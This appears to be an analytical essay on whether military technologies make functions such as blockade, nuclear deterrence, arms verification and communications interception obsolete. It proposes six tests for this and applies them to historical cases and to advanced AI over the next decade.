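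Scott was right about the battleship, but roughly a generation too early. During the First World War, German submarines did not sink a single one of Britain's modern battleships, and those ships protected the cruisers that enforced the blockade. The turning point came on 10 December 1941, when Japanese aircraft sank the battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* off Malaya in about two hours. American carrier aircraft sank the largest battleship ever built, Japan's *Yamato*, in April 1945. Navies still needed to destroy enemy fleets and control the sea, but they now used aircraft and submarines to do it. The "battleships" that President Trump announced in December 2025 would fight mainly with missiles.

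French naval officers had made much the same forecast in the 1880s, when the threat was the torpedo boat. Three generations predicted the end of the battleship, and only the last was right. Fye and colleagues would have scored the first two predictions as failures.

### Mistakes that forecasters repeat

The most common mistake is to confuse a method with the function it serves. Bloch saw that riflemen could not cross open ground and concluded that armies could not attack. Naval officers made the same mistake when they thought the end of patrols off enemy harbours meant the end of blockade ("Did torpedoes, mines and drones end the naval blockade?"). So did critics who thought no treaty could limit missiles that satellites could not count ("Did new missiles make arms control impossible to verify, and what would AI change?").

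The strategist Edward Luttwak did the most to explain why it is a mistake to leave out the enemy's response. *Strategy: The Logic of War and Peace* (1987) argues that war does not follow the ordinary logic of engineering, because the other side reacts. Unlike a river under a bridge, an enemy tries to defeat the weapon used against it, and tries harder the more damage the weapon does. A successful weapon therefore tends to become less effective. For the same reason, a good road is a bad choice for an advance if the enemy expects the attacker to take it.

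Luttwak's examples include the torpedo boat of the 1880s. It was good at only one thing, so navies could concentrate on countering that. They added searchlights, small quick-firing guns and nets, and then built destroyers to hunt the boats. But a battleship that needs a screen of destroyers is a more expensive way to control the sea than a battleship alone. A function can survive in this way and still become too expensive for a poorer country.

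Luttwak's argument does not show that every threatened function will survive, because a reaction has to be both possible and affordable. Nobody has found an affordable way to restore homeland defence against a large nuclear arsenal.

People also tend to judge a weapon when it is most surprising, before the enemy has had time to react. In October 1973 Egyptian infantry with Soviet guided missiles and rocket-propelled grenades met Israeli tanks with little infantry or artillery support. An Israeli division lost more than half of its nearly 300 tanks in about a day, and commentators around the world asked whether the tank was obsolete. But a soldier had to steer each missile by hand for up to 25 seconds of flight. Within days the Israelis were firing shells and machine guns at the operators' hiding places, and a week and a half into the war their tanks were crossing the Suez Canal.

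Demonstrations can mislead in the same way. In 1921 American bombers under General Billy Mitchell sank the captured German battleship *Ostfriesland*, which was at anchor with nobody aboard to steer it, fire back or pump out the water. That year the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet, quoted in War on the Rocks' *The Futures Problem*, asked whether the sight of a single enemy aircraft would not be enough to cause a panic. But cities bombed for years in the Second World War mostly kept working.

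Forecasters can also underestimate new weapons, because these often work badly at first. The naval analyst Brian McCue, also quoted in War on the Rocks, pointed out that experts once called the tank, the aeroplane, the radio and the machine gun useless. Kott recalls that in 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, thought intercontinental missiles would be impossible for many years. The Soviet Union tested one in 1957.

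### Why famous failures are weak evidence

Bloch, Bradley and Sandys are famous partly because events contradicted them. Muehlhauser observes that people argue for or against the possibility of long-range forecasting by listing a few striking successes or failures. Such lists don't show how often forecasts succeed.

Hardly anyone now quotes the people who correctly forecast that the horse would disappear from the battlefield. Forgetting successes like this can make forecasts look less accurate than they were. Suppose experts make 100 forecasts over a century that some weapon will end some method or function, and 50 come true. Writers later remember half of the failures, because they are funny or instructive, and a tenth of the successes, because by then the result seems obvious. A historian would find 25 failures and five successes, and might conclude that such forecasts are wrong five times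 out of six rather than half the time.

Some failed forecasts were also useful warnings. Wohlstetter's warning about American bombers ("Has any technology so far ended deterrence?") and the prediction that the NSA would lose its ability to intercept communications ("Did fibre optics and encryption end the interception of communications, and what would AI change?") both came with advice on how to avoid the danger, and in both cases the government changed its methods. Counting these forecasts simply as wrong would penalize forecasters whose warnings were heeded, and readers could wrongly assume that the functions would have survived without those changes.

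A fairer test would use every obsolescence forecast in a fixed set of documents, such as twenty years of one military journal, and record how each forecast should be interpreted before checking what happened. This would include unremarkable forecasts as well as famous ones. It would still miss functions that disappeared without anyone predicting it.

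## How could an analyst tell in advance whether a function will be transformed, relocated or lost?

An analyst can predict much of what will happen to a function by asking six questions about it, most of which need little expert knowledge of the new weapon. The answers rarely show when the change will come. They depend on the analyst writing down the intended effect, the adversary and what would count as failure before looking at the technology.

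Judging by the six questions, states will probably continue to blockade, deter, verify and intercept as AI advances over the next ten years, though the decisive step will usually be in a different place. The outlook is much worse for small nuclear arsenals, for intercepting the messages of whole populations and for checking what software a rival runs.

### Six tests

1. *Does anyone still want the effect?* Governments gave up privateering largely by agreement, and Vienna took down its walls partly to build a boulevard. An analyst who skips this question will blame a weapon for a political decision. Budgets and exercises are better evidence than official lists of functions.

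2. *Which step does the technology break?* To stop trade, a navy has to find a ship, learn what it carries, make it stop, and survive while doing so. Mines and torpedoes broke only the last step, and only near the enemy's harbours. Someone who predicts the end of a function but cannot name the broken step is usually predicting the end of a method.

3. *Is there another way to perform that step?* If there is, the function survives, either relocated or transformed. Physics closes off alternatives most firmly. Geography may close them for one state and leave them open for another, as in the Black Sea. Law is the weakest barrier, because governments under pressure reinterpret it.

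4. *How good does the performance have to be?* A blockade can leak and still work, but a shield against nuclear missiles cannot. In nuclear deterrence, the attacker is the one who needs near-perfection, which is the main reason deterrence has been so hard to break.

5. *Does the technology also help the threatened side, and can its answer arrive in time?* The analyst should compare the date when the threat enters service with the date when the answer does. Polaris submarines went on patrol two years after Wohlstetter's warning about bombers because the US Navy was already building them.

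6. *Do all the available methods fail from one cause?* Having several methods helps only if they fail separately. Bombers, silos and submarines had different weaknesses, so an attacker needed several breakthroughs. Fighters and anti-aircraft missiles shared one weakness, since a few atomic bombs getting past them were enough.

A function is likely to be lost if people still want it and either nothing can replace the step that the technology broke or every replacement fails for the same reason. Both conditions are more likely when the function must work almost perfectly. A function can also be lost temporarily if a replacement arrives late, as when armies in western Europe went two decades without being able to pursue a beaten enemy.

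### What happens when both sides spend more

The fifth question is the hardest to answer for AI, because AI helps both attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI built for defence may also speed up attack, and that the balance between the two may shift unpredictably. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when attacker and defender increase their effort in the same proportion, and found a pattern that makes the balance somewhat more predictable.

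In their model of hacking, a program contains N flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker has about A × (N − D) / N usable ones. In their model of missile attack, if each missile meets one interceptor with a hit probability P, then A × (1 − P) of A missiles get through. The table assumes 100 flaws and the 55 per cent hit rate of today's American interceptors.

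| Flaws found, or missiles and interceptors fired, by each side | Flaws the attacker can use | Missiles that get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 40.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 45 |

When hackers and defenders both search harder for software flaws, the hackers benefit at first, but the defenders benefit later because the number of flaws is finite and defenders can eventually find them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence works this way, since interceptors would get in one another's way before they could fill the sky. They are unsure whether defence against drone swarms does, because a defending drone can hover in place.

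An analyst should ask whether the defender could ever cover every point of attack. Submarine hunters, for example, can cover a strait but not an ocean.

The hacking model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. It also assumes that attacker and defender find flaws independently, although similar AI tools will probably find many of the same ones, which helps the defender. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the defender has to make the effort to look. If nobody looks for flaws in an old router, an attacker who finds 90 can use all 90.

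### Three old cases

The table applies the six questions to three earlier forecasts, using only what an analyst could have known in the year given.

| Question | Blockade of Germany, 1913 | Verifying missile limits, 1987 | NSA interception, 1999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does anyone want it? | Yes, the war plans relied on it | Yes, both governments were negotiating over it | Yes, Congress feared losing it |
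| Which step breaks? | Keeping warships safe off German ports | Counting missiles from orbit when they move or look alike | Catching signals in the air and reading encrypted ones |
| Is there another way? | Yes, at the exits from the North Sea, though lawyers might object | Yes on land, with a total ban and inspectors; none in sight for cruise missiles at sea | Yes, through cables, stolen codes and informers |
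| How good must it be? | Leaks are tolerable | It must catch a large violation early | A few good messages may be enough |
| Can the answer arrive in time? | Yes, the cruisers existed | Yes, inspectors could start within months | Doubtful, since the agency had to reorganise |
| Is there one common cause of failure? | No | Only at sea, inside closed launch tubes | Partly, since encryption spoils both radio and cable |
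| Verdict | Relocated | Relocated on land, no method at sea | Relocated if the agency reformed |

An analyst at the time could see the alternatives. The Soviet Union had accepted inspections of military exercises in 1986. A spy trial that same year revealed that American submarines had tapped a Soviet undersea cable in the 1970s. The NSA's *Dealing with the Future* had observed in about 1996 that current telecommunications were the best guide to future ones, because new networks grow out of installed ones. An analyst in 1999 could therefore expect many targets to stay readable for years.

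The tests give the right answer in all three cases, but this is very weak evidence for them because the same cases helped to shape them. Their gaps are more informative. An analyst in 1913 who took the law seriously could have wrongly ruled out the distant blockade. If the analyst had considered only whether Britain could continue to blockade, they would also have missed that Germany would soon be able to mount its own blockade with submarines.

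An analyst in 1987 would have needed to add a step to the chain to cover what a government would do after catching a violation. The United States later caught Russia's banned cruise missile but could not make Russia give it up. An analyst using the tests in 1999 would have found a way around fibre and encryption, but would probably have missed the servers of American email companies, which turned out to matter a great deal. An analyst who correctly predicts that a function will be relocated may therefore still be wrong about where.

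### Bradley's forecast, held back as a check

Bradley's 1949 forecast that large amphibious landings were over played no part in shaping the tests, so it is a slightly fairer trial of them. The advantage is slight because the landing at Inchon eleven months later is now well known.

The function of an amphibious assault was to put an army ashore on a defended coast and keep it supplied. The atomic bomb threatened one step in this, the massing of ships and troops at the landing place. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of invasion, that step matters because a defender who doesn't know where the attack will come has to spread out, and the attacker wins by concentrating. They use Normandy as their example, and suggest that if both sides had had much larger forces, the Germans could have defended every likely beach.

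Suppose 30 defending battalions cover ten beaches, three to each, and the attacker loses two battalions for every defending battalion it overcomes. If ten battalions can land on one beach, four get through. If fear of an atomic bomb limits the attacker to five on any beach, none get through, however many it has in total.

The answers to the other tests were discouraging in 1949. The helicopters that the Marines hoped to use carried fewer than a dozen men each. A landing did not tolerate failure well, and every way of supplying a large army needed a crowded port or beach. An analyst applying the tests would therefore have judged amphibious landings lost against an enemy with plenty of atomic bombs, at least until helicopters improved. Against an enemy without them, the analyst would have found no step of a landing that the bomb prevented, so an operation like the 1950 landing at Inchon would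 still have seemed possible.

An analyst could go wrong before asking the tests' first question, when naming the adversary. An American planner in 1949 would naturally have named the Soviet Union, concluded that the function was lost, and applied that conclusion to every war. The tests include nothing to correct this mistake.

An analyst relying on budgets would also have misjudged demand. In 1949 the United States was shrinking the Marines and had just withdrawn its troops from South Korea, so there seemed to be no demand for a landing there. That changed within days of the North Korean invasion in June 1950.

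The tests also measure only what a weapon could do, so they will tend to exaggerate the effect of weapons that governments are reluctant to use. The Soviet Union, North Korea's ally, had tested an atomic bomb before the Inchon landing but did not use one against it. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

### The four functions under advanced AI

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and six RAND colleagues (2026) divide warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. They conclude that American forces should use AI to exploit mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how.

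ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won* describes 950 cheap drones beating a smaller number of better ones, and says the argument for mass uses a formula from the First World War. The formula, usually called Lanchester's square law, calculates a force's strength as the quality of each weapon multiplied by the square of their number. If the 950 met 300 drones that were each nine times as effective, the cheap drones would win by 902,500 to 810,000. The formula assumes that every drone can fire at every other, which is rarely true over a large area.

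Whether AI helps hiding or finding more matters most here, because it affects the functions in opposite directions. If AI favours finding, blockaders, treaty monitors and interceptors gain, while missile submarines and trucks become less safe. If it favours hiding, the effects reverse. One trend in AI is therefore unlikely to end all four functions, but AI could still damage them unevenly, for example by exposing missile trucks while making false documents more convincing.

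The percentages below are rough judgements of the chance that each verdict will still look right in 2036. No formula produced them.

| Function | Where the decisive step goes | Verdict | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blockade by a strong navy | To software and analysts ashore, who identify ships | Relocated | 95% |
| Closing a strait with drones and mines | To shipowners and insurers, who decide whether to risk it | Already transformed, and stronger with AI | 80% |
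| Nuclear deterrence between the largest arsenals | To the protection of codes, patrol plans and command networks | Relocated | 90% |
| Nuclear deterrence by small arsenals | To the same places, with few weapons to spare | Relocated, with a real chance of loss | 65% |
| Verifying missile limits | To displays by the host country and software that counts | Relocated | 70% |
| Verifying limits on training AI | To chip makers and cloud companies | Possible, but fragile | 50% |
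| Verifying the software in a rival's weapons | Nowhere | No available method | 90% |
| Intercepting chosen targets | To AI assistants and human sources | Relocated | 90% |
| Bulk interception | To old archives and badly protected networks | Shrinks after some good years | 60% |

Blockade gets the highest figure because it can work even if some ships get through, and because a tanker can still be found when its owner is concealed. The main change is that more actors can threaten shipping. In CFR's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, says that many countries and even militant groups like the Houthis now have some form of precision strike. More straits will therefore have a neighbour able to frighten ships away.

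Deterrence between the states with the largest arsenals scores almost as high. The doubt comes mostly from the sixth question, because one stolen set of patrol plans could expose a whole fleet. Better sonar software is a smaller worry, partly because there is little data to train it on. A US Navy official told Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, that the navy keeps only a minuscule share of the data its warships produce.

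Deterrence also requires an enemy to believe it will be safe if it holds back. Erica Lonergan argues in an essay for Perry World House that AI could weaken this reassurance if governments let software make decisions that nobody can quickly reverse. Deterrence might then fail even if every submarine survived, and none of the six questions would have helped an analyst predict this.

The main doubt about missile verification is whether it will still be needed, since Washington and Moscow have had no treaty to verify since February 2026. The doubt about interception is whether an agency can trust what it intercepts. In *Military Deception*, a commentary for War on the Rocks, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) imagined a military that adds the telltale marks of AI forgery to its genuine signals so that an eavesdropper's software discards them. An agency could then still intercept the signals but lose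 much of the benefit.

### If AI outruns the countermeasures

The main objection to these verdicts is that history is a poor guide to a technology that improves this fast. Navies, treaty negotiators and codebreakers had years to respond to threats that came from research done at human speed.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the length of the mostly software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would grow about a hundredfold in two years, the time between Wohlstetter's warning and the first Polaris patrol. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* with more uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, although the task lengths could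 be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

AI is also speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic that found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the gain to AI doing research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

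One reply is that progress on software tasks may not carry over to weapons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolations from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's measurements of their own internal work. The extrapolated task lengths were 33 and 41 times too long. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI useful.

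The difference seems to depend on whether a computer can check the result. Pruet and colleagues suggest that today's methods will solve any problem where success is measurable, given enough data and computing power. A hacker knows at once whether an attack on a phone has worked, but a submarine hunter who hears a faint tone may never learn whether a submarine was there. AI should therefore change the interception of communications sooner than it changes submarine hunting.

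The other reply is that armed forces adopt technology slowly. According to Steckler's summary of Horowitz's "adoption-capacity theory", the speed of adoption depends on money and on how much an organisation has to change. Expensive methods favour established powers, while methods that require major reorganisation favour newcomers, who have less to dismantle. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz worries that American companies will lead in AI breakthroughs while the government lags in using them, and that China may start later but adopt faster.

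Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, lists eight barriers to military AI, including culture, procurement, factories and testing. The US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, likewise blames American institutions rather than technology. Black, Eken and colleagues conclude in *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a study for the British government, that the benefits depend on how quickly states adapt their institutions. Steckler expects a war with China to lower most of the barriers, but possibly too late.

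Some AI spreads through armed forces quickly. According to an official whom Steckler cites, image-recognition software raised the number of targets the American military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding a language model raised it to 5,000. The software fitted into work people were already doing. In Iran it helped the United States strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, but the strikes did not produce the strategic results Washington wanted.

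Slow adoption delays countermeasures too, so the outcome depends on which side has more building to do. Suppose software that finds missile trucks in existing satellite pictures needs five years of research and three months to install, while the defender's tunnels need no research but take three years to dig. If both sides start on the same day, the tunnels are ready two and a quarter years before the software. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the software is ready after nine months, two and a quarter years before the tunnels.

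AI is therefore most dangerous where the threat is software and the countermeasure requires concrete, steel or replacing equipment across a whole government, as with missile trucks and old encryption. It is least dangerous where the threat needs thousands of satellites and the countermeasure is a decoy. Blockade is in little danger either way. The objection is a good reason to be less confident about small arsenals, which often depend on trucks. It also means that governments can take reassurance from the historical record only if they start slow countermeasures before the threat appears.

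### Signs to watch

Horowitz rejects the idea of looking for the one test result that would make AI "the next nuclear weapon", because a general-purpose technology affects power in many ways at once. Analysts can instead watch for smaller changes that would move the verdicts:

- A nuclear state keeps more submarines at sea, puts bombers on alert, or lets more officers order a launch. Any of these would suggest that it thinks its force is exposed.
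- A navy replaces the codes or communications equipment on all its missile submarines at short notice, which may mean that it has found a breach.
- Britain, France or the United States delays or cancels new missile submarines for a reason other than cost.
- One country launches hundreds of radar satellites or interceptors, or the price of an interceptor falls below that of the missile it has to stop.
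- Insurance for a threatened strait stays expensive after attacks fall, which would show that fear alone can keep ships away.
- A navy demonstrates a mine that reliably lets chosen merchant ships pass.
- Two nuclear rivals agree to open silos for each other's satellites, or a government accused of cheating escapes pressure by calling a genuine photograph a fake.
- The computing power needed to train a dangerous AI model falls faster than negotiators can lower the limits.
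- Brokers who buy secret flaws in phones raise their prices sharply, a sign that flaws are getting scarce.
- Governments demand access to what AI assistants have read, which would suggest that they can no longer get into the devices.
- AI breaks a second or third post-quantum encryption method before engineers have finished installing the first.
- AI does well on research that no computer can mark, and the gap that Naam measured between benchmarks and real work closes.
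- Armed forces field AI widely. War on the Rocks argues that breadth of use matters more than having the most advanced system first, and that the Pentagon's ability to test what it deploys is lagging.
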